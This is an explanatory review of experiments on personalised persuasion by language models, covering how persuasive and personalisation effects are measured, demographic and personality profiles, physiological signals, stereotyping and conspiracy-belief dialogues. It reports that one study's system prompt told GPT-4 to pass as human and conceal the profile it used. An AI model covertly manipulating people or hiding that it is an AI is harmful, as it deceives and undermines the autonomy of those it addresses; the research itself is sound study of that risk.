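# Measurement problems in experiments on personalised language-model persuasion

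## What an experiment on personalised persuasion measures

Personalised persuasion is the attempt to change what someone thinks or does through a message or conversation that uses information about them. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have run many experiments in which a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text) does the persuading. For some participants but not others, the researchers include a profile in the model's input, with facts such as the participant's age, political party or personality scores. They then compare the two groups to learn whether the profile makes the model more persuasive, and by how much.

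The question comes from political microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to people according to data about them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) recounts that print, radio and television let a campaign choose little more than which channel's audience to reach, whereas the internet lets it address narrow groups and sometimes single people. Microtargeting became notorious through claims about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its part in the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union and the 2016 US presidential election. However, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites studies that found only a limited advantage. Targeting helps only if different messages work best on different people. It was also expensive, since somebody had to profile the recipients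 and then write a version for each type. A language model cuts the cost of the writing to almost nothing, which is why *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) expects it to make personalised persuasion scalable. Unlike a leaflet, a language model can also reply to the recipient.

### The usual procedure

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) followed the usual plan on an unusually large scale. Its three studies counted 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. All were adults in the United Kingdom recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research for pay. The pay is small; for example, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid £2.50 for a session with a median length of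 16 minutes in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

Each participant in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues first passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and gave some basic demographic information. The software then picked one political issue at random and asked how far the participant agreed with three statements about it, on a scale from 0 to 100. A survey answer like this, about what a person thinks, is an attitude outcome. The participant also explained the answer in a text box. The first answer lets researchers adjust for differences in people's initial views, which makes the later comparison more precise. In some conditions, the model also received the score and the written explanation to use for personalisation.

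Next came random assignment, in which chance alone decides each participant's condition, so that the groups differ on average only in how the researchers treat them. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised which model a participant encountered, whether it had personal information, which of eight rhetorical strategies its instructions prescribed, and whether it held a conversation or delivered a single message of about 200 words. Some participants entered a control group, which answered the same questions without any attempt at persuasion.

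The model's instructions named the position it should argue for, and the simplest version added only that it should be as persuasive as it could. Participants had to exchange at least two turns with the model, after which they could leave without losing their fee or continue for up to ten turns in total. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Afterwards everyone answered the same attitude questions again, wrote down the reason for any change and rated the conversation. The session ended with a debriefing to tell participants what the researchers had withheld, which in some designs is a good deal. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, for example, people learned only at the debriefing whether they had debated a human or OpenAI's GPT-4.

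Some people quit between assignment and the final question, and if more of them quit in one condition than in another, the groups are no longer comparable. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of people quit, and there was some sign that the rate differed across conditions. When the researchers replaced each missing answer with the person's first answer, assuming that those who left had not changed their minds, their main results stayed substantively the same.

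### The persuasive effect and the personalisation effect

The persuasive effect is the average outcome among people exposed to the persuasion minus the average among people who were not. Subtracting each participant's first answer from the second doesn't isolate this effect, because a session can move people for reasons unrelated to the persuader. In the final version of the debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had just defended. The paper cites earlier findings that people harden in their views when they put them into words. A before-and-after difference mixes this self-persuasion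 with the opponent's effect, while a comparison between groups that all did the same arguing cancels out the self-persuasion.

The personalisation effect is the average outcome with personalisation minus the average outcome in the generic baseline, which uses the same model, task and format without personalisation. For example, suppose an experiment has four groups that start with the same average answer, and a higher final answer means more agreement with the persuader.

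| Condition | Average final answer (0–100) | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no persuasion | 50 | – |
| Human persuader | 54.7 | 4.7 |
| Generic model | 58 | 8 |
| Personalised model | 58.5 | 8.5 |

The personalised model has a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. Its lead over the human persuader is 58.5 minus 54.7, or 3.8 points. Its personalisation effect is 58.5 minus 58, or 0.5 points. All three figures are correct, but only the last isolates the value of the profile. The generic model leads the human by 3.3 points, so most of the 3.8-point lead would remain without the profile.

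The personalisation effect is also the difference between two persuasive effects: (58.5 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 0.5. The control group's average of 50 cancels out. An experiment therefore doesn't need a control group to measure the personalisation effect, but it does need a generic baseline, however many participants it has.

A difference between two values on a scale of 0 to 100 is measured in percentage points, so a rise from 50 to 58 is 8 percentage points, but it is also an increase of 16 per cent. Researchers report both kinds of figure. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to rely on facts and evidence, the persuasive effect was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told the models to be persuasive. This is a gain of about 2.3 points, or 27 per cent. In the invented experiment, the lead over the human is about 80 per cent of the human's effect, and the personalisation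 effect is about 6 per cent of the generic model's effect.

The invented figures are close to measured ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found a personalisation effect of 0.43 percentage points, averaged over several methods of personalising. Without personal information, the same models had a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the personalisation effect ran from 0.22 to 0.64. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Because this interval lies wholly above zero and ends at 0.64, the data fit poorly both with personal information making no difference and with a gain of several points.

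### What published headlines report

Press coverage and abstracts report all three kinds of number, usually without specifying which. The title of the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* refers to a persuasive effect. In the two studies it discusses, people's political attitudes shifted after conversations with a model, which would be worth knowing even if a profile added nothing. The best-known result of Salvi and colleagues is the model's advantage over human persuaders. People who debated a personalised GPT-4 had 81.2 per cent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated another person. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Their experiment had no control group that received no persuasion, so it cannot measure a persuasive effect in the sense used here.

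Reports differ in the importance they give to personalisation. Matz and colleagues reported, from studies with 1,788 participants in total, that personalised messages by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith's news release for the American Association for the Advancement of Science on the work of Hackenburg and colleagues, lists prompting and post-training as the dominant levers, but not personalisation. Post-training is the further training that a model undergoes after it has learned from its main body of text. Both reports can be true, because an effect can be distinguishable from zero and still be small compared with the alternatives.

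*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the 81.2 per cent as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data". The figure is the lead over human debaters, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The same data include a comparison with a GPT-4 that lacked personal information, but the result is much less certain. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew their earlier statement that this difference was statistically significant (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now report 48.7 per cent higher odds with personalisation, with a confidence interval from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. That interval includes both no personalisation effect and one that more than doubles the odds.

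### The decisions that fix what an experiment can show

Six decisions determine which of these numbers an experiment can produce and how trustworthy the result is. Researchers make nearly all of these decisions before the first participant arrives.

Researchers have to choose what to tell the model about each participant. A profile may hold demographic facts, personality scores, the participant's own words or some mixture, and the model can use it in different ways. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that matches its manner of speaking to a participant's personality from one that fits the framing and emphasis of its arguments to a participant's demographic facts and values. Testing one kind of assistant provides little evidence about the other.

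Experimenters also have to make sure that the model uses the personal information it receives. A model can be given a profile and still write much the same text as it would without one. A null result then reflects the instructions and doesn't show whether personal information makes the text more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) had its assistant explicitly mention participants' backgrounds because earlier studies had reported failed attempts at personalisation.

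Whether personalisation appears to work can depend on what the personalised message is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals did better in both studies than falsely personalised ones, which the model had written for a different kind of person, but they beat generic appeals in only one. In chat experiments, even a generic model can adjust to what the participant types, so the personalisation effect is what the profile adds beyond what the conversation reveals.

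Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. They can ask people how convincing a message was, ask again what they think about the issue, or observe what they do, and these measures can give different results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats participants' ratings of how convincing a message is (perceived persuasiveness) and changes in their attitudes as separate outcomes. Attitudes and behaviour may differ even more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

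The delay before the final question is easy to overlook because, as Noels and colleagues found, nearly all studies measure persuasion straight after exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. That figure describes the persuasive effect of the conversation, and the small extra gain from personalisation may fade at a different rate.

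Last, they choose a sample. A larger sample can detect smaller effects, which matters because personalisation effects may be very small. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each type of opponent and attributed their inconclusive comparison partly to limited numbers. The make-up of the sample also determines whom the result describes. Paid survey-takers are not a cross-section of any country, though when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their participants to match the British population by age, sex and education, their key estimates barely changed.

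## Giving the model a profile: demographics and personality traits

Experimenters usually fill a profile either with demographic and political facts, such as age, education and party, or with scores for psychological traits, such as how outgoing someone is. A model told that its reader is a religious conservative aged 61 who left education after high school has to guess what such people tend to believe and which arguments would appeal to them. If it is told instead that the reader is outgoing, it has to guess which tone and selling points outgoing people prefer, without any information about their opinions. Even when the model uses the profile, the information may be wrong, or the model may draw the wrong conclusion from correct information.

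### Demographic and political facts

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 demographic profiles and measured the effect on 8,587 US adults recruited through Prolific. Participants first reported seven demographic attributes (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation and location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). The researchers chose these ten because earlier work on microtargeting had used them and a real campaign could find them in voter databases.

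The experiment's software inserted some of a participant's answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a message for that person. The prompt listed the attributes of "person X" and asked for an argument of around 200 words to persuade person X to agree with a given position. A system message (standing instructions that the model receives before the prompt) told it to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the attributes. It also told the model to pass as human and never to mention the attributes directly, since people tend to disapprove of microtargeting when they notice it.

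Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Sixty-four per cent received a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their attributes, 16 per cent received a generic message, 10 per cent received a falsely personalised message based on attributes they didn't have, and 10 per cent formed a control group. Everyone then answered five questions about one of four political issues. The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind of message and the personalisation effect, in percentage points.

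| Issue | Generic message | Tailored message | Personalisation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | −0.66 |
| Average of the four | 6.20 | 4.83 | −1.37 |

The tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones on sanctions and NATO. They did better on digital privacy, but chance could easily explain the difference. Hardly anything moved opinion on renewable energy, which most participants already supported strongly. The average difference has a p-value of 0.226, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 23 of 100 such experiments if the profile made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from that p-value, runs from roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. The experiment is therefore evidence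 against a large benefit from tailoring, but a small one remains possible.

More information didn't clearly help either. Each additional attribute was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one. No single attribute stood out. Age made the only significant difference among the subgroups Hackenburg and Margetts examined. Tailored messages were more persuasive to people aged 46 or older than to younger people.

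The generic and tailored conditions differed in their instructions as well as in the profile. The system message described GPT-4 as a political persuasion expert in the generic condition, and as an expert in microtargeting in the tailored condition, where it also told the model to use the profile without revealing the facts in it. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the profile and the instructions for using it, and the secrecy rule may have weakened the tailored arguments.

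These results come from a single prompt and a model that wrote its messages in July 2023. Hackenburg and Margetts expected that better models or other designs might show an advantage, and in an interview for the Oxford Internet Institute, *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (2024), Hackenburg suggested that a model could make more use of information about a person in a longer conversation. The later British studies by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not test demographics alone, but the small advantage they found, 0.43 points, lies inside the interval from the 2024 experiment, so the two results are compatible.

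Other researchers have not found a large advantage. In two studies on controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 demographic facts to use in debates, but their corrected comparison is too imprecise to settle the question.

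### Traits from a questionnaire

Most work on traits uses the Big Five model, which describes personality by openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers can measure these traits with a questionnaire, such as the one Matz and colleagues used, which asks people how much they agree with 30 statements about themselves. An algorithm can also infer the traits from data such as Facebook likes, the wording of posts or credit card spending. A company or campaign would usually have to rely on inference, because few customers or voters fill in a personality test for it.

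Matz and colleagues took all their participants' scores from questionnaires. In six of their seven sub-studies, the model received no information about participants. It wrote texts for types of people, with prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and the researchers then checked whether extraverts liked the advertisement written for extraverts more than introverts did. This measures a matching effect, the advantage of a message that fits a person's trait over one that fits a different trait or the opposite end of the same trait. It doesn't measure a personalisation effect, because the comparison includes no generic message.

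The table lists the effects on ratings of persuasiveness. In Studies 1 to 3, an effect of 0.36 for openness means that people one standard deviation higher in openness rated the matching advertisement as 0.36 standard deviations more persuasive. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) In Study 4, the figure is the increase in ratings from reading a personalised advertisement instead of a generic one.

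| Study | Participants | Messages and traits | Comparison | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads, Big Five | Ad for the opposite end of the trait | Openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29, extraversion 0.40; agreeableness not significant |
| 1b | 471 | As in 1a | As in 1a | Openness 0.16, conscientiousness 0.20, extraversion 0.29; agreeableness not significant |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, Big Five | Ad for the opposite end of the trait | Openness 0.19, extraversion 0.19; the other two not significant |
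| 2 | 192 | Exercise appeals, focus on gains or on avoiding losses | Appeal for the other focus | 0.12, not significant |
| 2 | 192 | Climate speeches, moral values | Four speeches for other values | Loyalty 0.17, fairness 0.25, authority 0.22; purity and care not significant |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads, Big Five | Ads for other traits, one at a time | Openness 0.24, extraversion 0.35 |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches, political ideology | Liberal-leaning against conservative-leaning speeches | 0.18 |
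| 3c | 320 | iPhone ads and climate speeches | Each person saw one version of each, at random | iPhone 0.25, speeches 0.23 |
| 4 | 297 | Rome trip and sneaker ads, one trait per person | Generic ad | Rome 0.31; sneakers 0.12, not significant |

GPT-3 wrote the iPhone advertisements, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. Study 1b repeated Study 1a but told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that an AI had written them and aimed them at different personalities. Neither disclosure changed the matching effects.

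Study 3c deserves more weight than the earlier studies because no participant saw both the extraverted and the introverted version. People who see the two side by side may notice the contrast and work out what the researchers want. The effects on ratings held up in Study 3c, but the effects on how much people said they would pay did not. In Study 3a, participants had offered $33 more for the phone in the extraverted advertisement for each standard deviation of extraversion. In Study 3c, the corresponding effect was close to zero and not significant.

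Only Study 4 gave the model information about a particular person and compared the result with a generic baseline. Matz and colleagues invited back people whose personality scores they had collected six to nine months earlier. For each person, they chose whichever of openness, extraversion and conscientiousness was furthest from the middle of the range. For example, someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness received an advertisement written for a person low in conscientiousness. The researchers had first tried giving ChatGPT the whole profile, but it wrote a separate sentence for each trait.

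Participants who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more. The differences for Nike sneakers were in the same direction but not significant. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes. However, the Rome prompt named the trait ("scores low on the Big Five personality trait of Conscientiousness"), while the sneaker prompt described it in adjectives ("disorganized and careless"), so either the product or the prompt could explain the difference in results.

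Matz and colleagues count 33 effects across their studies. Of these, 30 are in the expected direction and 20 are significant. This is good evidence that people prefer texts that suit their personality. The evidence that giving a model a person's personality profile makes its texts more effective is much weaker, since it comes from one sample and two products, and there was no clear effect for one of the products.

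### Traits that a model infers

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied only one personality trait, openness, the tendency to seek new experiences rather than prefer the familiar and traditional. A language model predicted from each advertisement's wording the openness of the people who would find it attractive. The participants' own openness came from a 12-item questionnaire, which they answered after rating ten political advertisements for persuasiveness.

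The researchers then calculated how badly each advertisement fitted each person:

mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A person at +1 and an advertisement at −0.5 have a mismatch of 1.5. If matching works, ratings should fall as the mismatch grows, so the coefficient should be negative.

Studies 1a and 1b used ten real Facebook advertisements from the United Kingdom. The coefficient was −0.07 with 440 participants and −0.08 with 804, both clearly different from zero. Studies 2a and 2b had a model rewrite Facebook advertisements. The prompt explained openness and asked for a version that would appeal to people high or low in it. About 800 people took part in each study, and each saw one version of each advertisement at random. The coefficient was −0.01 with GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance,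 and −0.03 with ChatGPT (confidence interval −0.04 to −0.02). Simchon and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model, although ChatGPT's prompt had an extra instruction to make the text slightly more persuasive to its audience.

Generated text thus produced less than half the matching effect of the real advertisements. Simchon and colleagues call their effects rather small but argue that they add up. They simulated 100,000 people and estimated that moving from the median mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. The simulation counted people as persuaded when their rating of an advertisement passed the midpoint of a five-point scale. The studies did not measure whether votes or political views changed. They also lacked a generic version written by a model.

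Two later papers extend this work without filling that gap. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared targeted with non-targeted political advertisements in three studies, with and without a pop-up warning. The targeted advertisements were still more persuasive when people saw the warning, consistent with Study 1b by Matz and colleagues, in which disclosure made no difference. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had models and human experts write advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the model's version 51.1 per cent of the time, which is statistically a tie. Because the models and the experts both personalised their advertisements, this result shows how well the models write copy compared with the experts, but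 not whether personalisation helped.

### How errors in a trait shrink the effect

Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a computer with access to 300 Facebook likes judged a person's personality more accurately than their spouse did. But the computer's judgements could still contain a good deal of error, and errors in measuring a trait shrink the measured effect of matching messages to it.

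Suppose that an algorithm labels everyone as either an introvert or an extravert and is right 70 per cent of the time. A message that fits a person's type moves them 2 points further than a generic message, and a message for the opposite type moves them 2 points less far. Of 100 people, 70 receive a fitting message and 30 receive the wrong one. The average gain over the generic message is (70 × 2 − 30 × 2) / 100 = 0.8 points, which is 40 per cent of the 2 points that correct labels would have produced.

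The matching effect shrinks in the same proportion. With correct labels, the difference between a fitting and an unfitting message is 4 points. With these labels, messages that fit the label average 0.8 points above the generic message and messages that don't fit it average 0.8 below, a difference of 1.6. In general, if the label is right with probability *a* and wrong labels do as much harm as right ones do good, the fraction 2*a* − 1 of the effect remains. This fraction is 80 per cent when labels are 90 per cent accurate and zero when they are 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than chance.

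The assumption of equal harm matters a great deal. If *a* is the accuracy of the labels, *g* the gain from a fitting message and *h* the harm from an unfitting one, the average gain over a generic message is *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*. With 70 per cent accuracy and a gain of 2 points, the average gain is 1.4 points if mistakes are harmless, but only 0.2 if each mistake does 4 points of harm. Real mistakes are probably less harmful than the average mismatch, because an algorithm most easily mislabels people near the middle of the scale, who may not much mind which version they get. Matz and colleagues made serious mislabelling less likely by choosing each person's most extreme trait.

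Errors in continuous scores also shrink the measured effect. If the errors are unrelated to how people respond, the standardised effect shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the score and the true trait, so a score that correlates 0.5 with the trait shows half the effect. Questionnaire scores are far more accurate than that, but still imperfect. When participants in Study 4 retook the personality test, their new scores correlated 0.88 on average with their old ones. Matz and colleagues point out that estimates from digital traces might contain much more error or go out of date. Their results therefore show roughly what matching can achieve with good information. Matching should achieve less in a campaign that infers traits, and if an experiment that infers them finds no effect, the reason may be inaccurate labels rather than an ineffective strategy.

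### Signals from the body

A model can also receive information about a person's state from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size while they talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of each participant's four conversations, the model was told how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest turn, along with the resting averages for both. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

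In the first two conversations, participants rated the model's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference fell to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of tiredness or familiarity. Over all four conversations, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

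These are large effects, but the signals may not have caused them. The model was told to infer the person's emotional state and choose a suitable tone only when it also had the signals. In a preliminary test by the same researchers, these instructions made a large difference. Four judges looked for signs that the model was adapting to emotion and found them in 99.6 per cent of judgements when the model had both signals and instructions, 15.1 per cent when it had only instructions, 2.8 per cent when it had only signals, and 7.1 per cent when it had neither.

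Only the combination reliably changed the text, but this does not show that the model inferred anyone's emotions correctly. Some of the changes had no obvious connection with the person. On average, 68 per cent of the model's replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92 per cent when it did not. Participants may simply have found a more assertive opponent more convincing. A third condition could test this by giving the model the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate.

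### Whether traits work better than demographics

Matz and Teeny, two of the researchers behind the trait studies, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts's null result in a letter. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the letter argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that they should have expected a null result from using "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but found the second puzzling. They replied that decades of political science connect party, race, age and gender with how people vote and respond to messages. Campaigns also have ready access to these facts, but seldom to psychological traits.

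Comparing the results directly doesn't resolve the dispute, because the studies differ in almost every other respect as well.

| | Hackenburg and Margetts | Matz and colleagues, Study 4 | Simchon and colleagues, Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | One to nine demographic and political facts | One trait | One trait |
| Did the model receive it about the participant? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject | Political issues | A trip and sneakers | Political advertisements |
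| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Comparison | Generic message | Generic message | Version for the opposite end of the trait |
| Outcome | Agreement with a position | Rating of the advertisement, willingness to pay | Rating of the advertisement |
| Participants | 8,587 | 297 | About 800 |

Two of these differences make the trait studies more likely to find an effect, whatever the profile contains. A comparison with the opposite version adds the harm from a bad match to the gain from a good one. People can also find an advertisement more convincing without changing their minds, so ratings may pick up an effect that measures of attitude miss.

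One result from Matz and colleagues suggests that these differences matter more than the kind of information. In Study 2, political ideology predicted which climate speeches people preferred with an effect of 0.22, about the same as the significant effects for moral values (0.17 to 0.25). Hackenburg and Margetts also tested ideology, as one of ten attributes, and found no detectable advantage over the others. Knowing someone's ideology therefore appears useful when people choose between speeches for liberals and conservatives, but not when researchers test whether a tailored message changes more minds than a generic one.

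This is at most weak evidence, because the models, prompts and messages differed too. Still, the case for traits currently rests on Study 4, which was about holidays and shoes. Hackenburg said in the interview that he thought more intimate attributes were unlikely to help much if basic ones did not, but added that nobody should rely on his opinion. To test the claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive a generic message, one based on a demographic profile or one based on a trait profile, and keep the model, issue, length and outcome the same.

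### Writing to a stereotype

If the prompt says only that the reader is a woman over 65, the model can tailor its argument to her only by generalising about women over 65. That generalisation may be accurate for the group but wrong for her. The arithmetic for mislabelled introverts then applies here too, even though every fact in her profile is correct. If 70 per cent of a group respond well to the argument chosen for that group and the rest respond equally badly, the average gain is only 40 per cent of what it could be.

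One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer for their null result is that the model wrote for the typical member of each group. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and earlier research suggests that this training pushes a model towards the most common view in a group. All Democrats would then receive the argument for the typical Democrat, which some would find off-putting. This would fit the results on China and NATO, where tailoring made messages less persuasive, but the experiment did not test it. Tailoring may equally have taken up some of the 200 words that the generic message used for its best argument.

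Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, looked for stereotypes in model-written messages. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 wrote short messages about energy and climate for men or women and for four age groups. Some messages argued for fossil fuels and others for clean energy. Across the models, messages for men and younger people were more assertive, while those for women and older people focused more on warmth, care and tradition. The differences grew when the prompt also specified a region and a theme, as a real campaign's prompt probably would.

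To compare how forcefully the models addressed each group, Islam scored each message by adding three quantities:

- **Agency:** (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*), where *H* counts verbs that present people as taking charge and *L* counts verbs that present them as passive.
- **Certainty:** (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*), where *C* counts words such as "must" and *D* counts hedges such as "might".
- **Commands:** 0.1 for each verb in the imperative.

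If a message has six high-agency verbs and two low-agency ones, it scores 0.5 for agency. Three certain words and one hedge add 0.5, and two commands add 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Messages for men scored higher than messages for women, but the pattern for age varied between models.

Islam calls this an index of persuasion bias, but it measures wording, and no readers took part. A forceful message may persuade less than a gentle one. The only subgroup difference that Hackenburg and Margetts found was that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people, which is the opposite of what one might fear. They used a different model and different issues, so this doesn't show that older readers like being written to as older readers. But it does mean that an experimenter who finds stereotypes in the messages can't assume they explain a null result.

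Trait profiles carry the same risk. Matz and colleagues told ChatGPT not to mention personality in its advertisements for Rome, but one it wrote for extraverts ended by inviting them to "experience the extraverted side of life".

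## Giving the model the person's own words: stated views and past conversations

With only a profile, the model has to infer what a reader thinks about an issue and why. Researchers can instead ask the reader and give the model the answer. Suppose two people of the same age, party and personality both believe that NASA faked the moon landings. One points to the flag, which seems to flutter where there is no wind. The other doesn't believe a government would tell the truth about something so important. A good reply to the first is that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. The second may be more persuaded by the argument that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. The model couldn't choose between these arguments using only demographic facts and personality scores.

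Giving the model a person's stated reasons is therefore a different treatment from giving it a profile. The model can use the reasons to answer the person's own argument, whereas a profile describes what kind of person is reading. Stated reasons also reduce the risk of writing to a stereotype, because the model relies less on generalisations about a group. But people can supply reasons only if they have a view and can put it into words, and writing them down may itself change the view. The view may harden, as in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, or the writer may notice gaps in their argument. An experiment on stated reasons should therefore ask every participant to write them down, then randomise whose model receives them.

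### Arguing against conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments that give the model a person's stated reasons concern conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, started from the idea that people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced a particular person.

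Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or events that led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the account into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated the sentence at 50 or higher.

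The study then randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their theory. The model's system prompt included the theory, the participant's reasons and the rating, and the participant's written account was the opening message. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a conversation of the same length about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets.

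In the first study, with 774 participants, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the conversation, 27.4 per cent of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded two months later. In the second study, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group (10.1 to 14.7).

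The account shaped the outcome measure as well as the treatment, because participants rated a sentence that the model had written from it. If that sentence included someone's favourite piece of evidence, a lower rating might mean only that the person had given up the evidence and kept the theory. Costello and colleagues could check this for 303 participants whose theory closely resembled an item on a standard list, which everyone had rated before and after the conversation. Belief in those fixed items still fell by 12 points more than in the control group.

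These persuasive effects are large, but they don't show how much the personal account contributed. Every participant who heard arguments against their theory heard them from a model that had the account, and the comparison group talked about something else. The 12.3 points therefore combine the effects of the account, the evidence, the length of the text and the participant's chance to reply. The data are consistent with the account adding 0.3 points, if a model that knew only the name of the theory would have lowered belief by 12, and with it adding 8.3, if that model would have lowered belief by only 4.

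Comparison with earlier research doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either. Costello and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their own two studies. But much of that earlier work had a different aim, such as building resistance in advance, or tested arguments on people who weren't selected for believing the theory. The larger effects could therefore come from the choice of participants, the quality of the evidence or the tailoring.

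### Removing one ingredient at a time

Two years later, the same three researchers tried to find out why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the original treatment and then changed one feature at a time. Study 1 used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants, and Study 2 used GPT-5.2 with 903. The table shows how far belief fell on the 100-point scale. The last column compares each condition with the original treatment in the same study, after adjusting for initial belief. Each 95 per cent credible interval in that column has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference, given the statistical model's assumptions.

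| Condition | What changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from original treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | | |
| Original treatment | – | 10.9 | – |
| Just the facts | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | Replies about half as long | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Adversarial | Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
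| Overt | Participants told the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Abstracted summary | Rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief first | First rating came before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | Model told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
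| **Study 2** | | | |
| Original treatment | – | 14.6 | – |
| Single message | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Control | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

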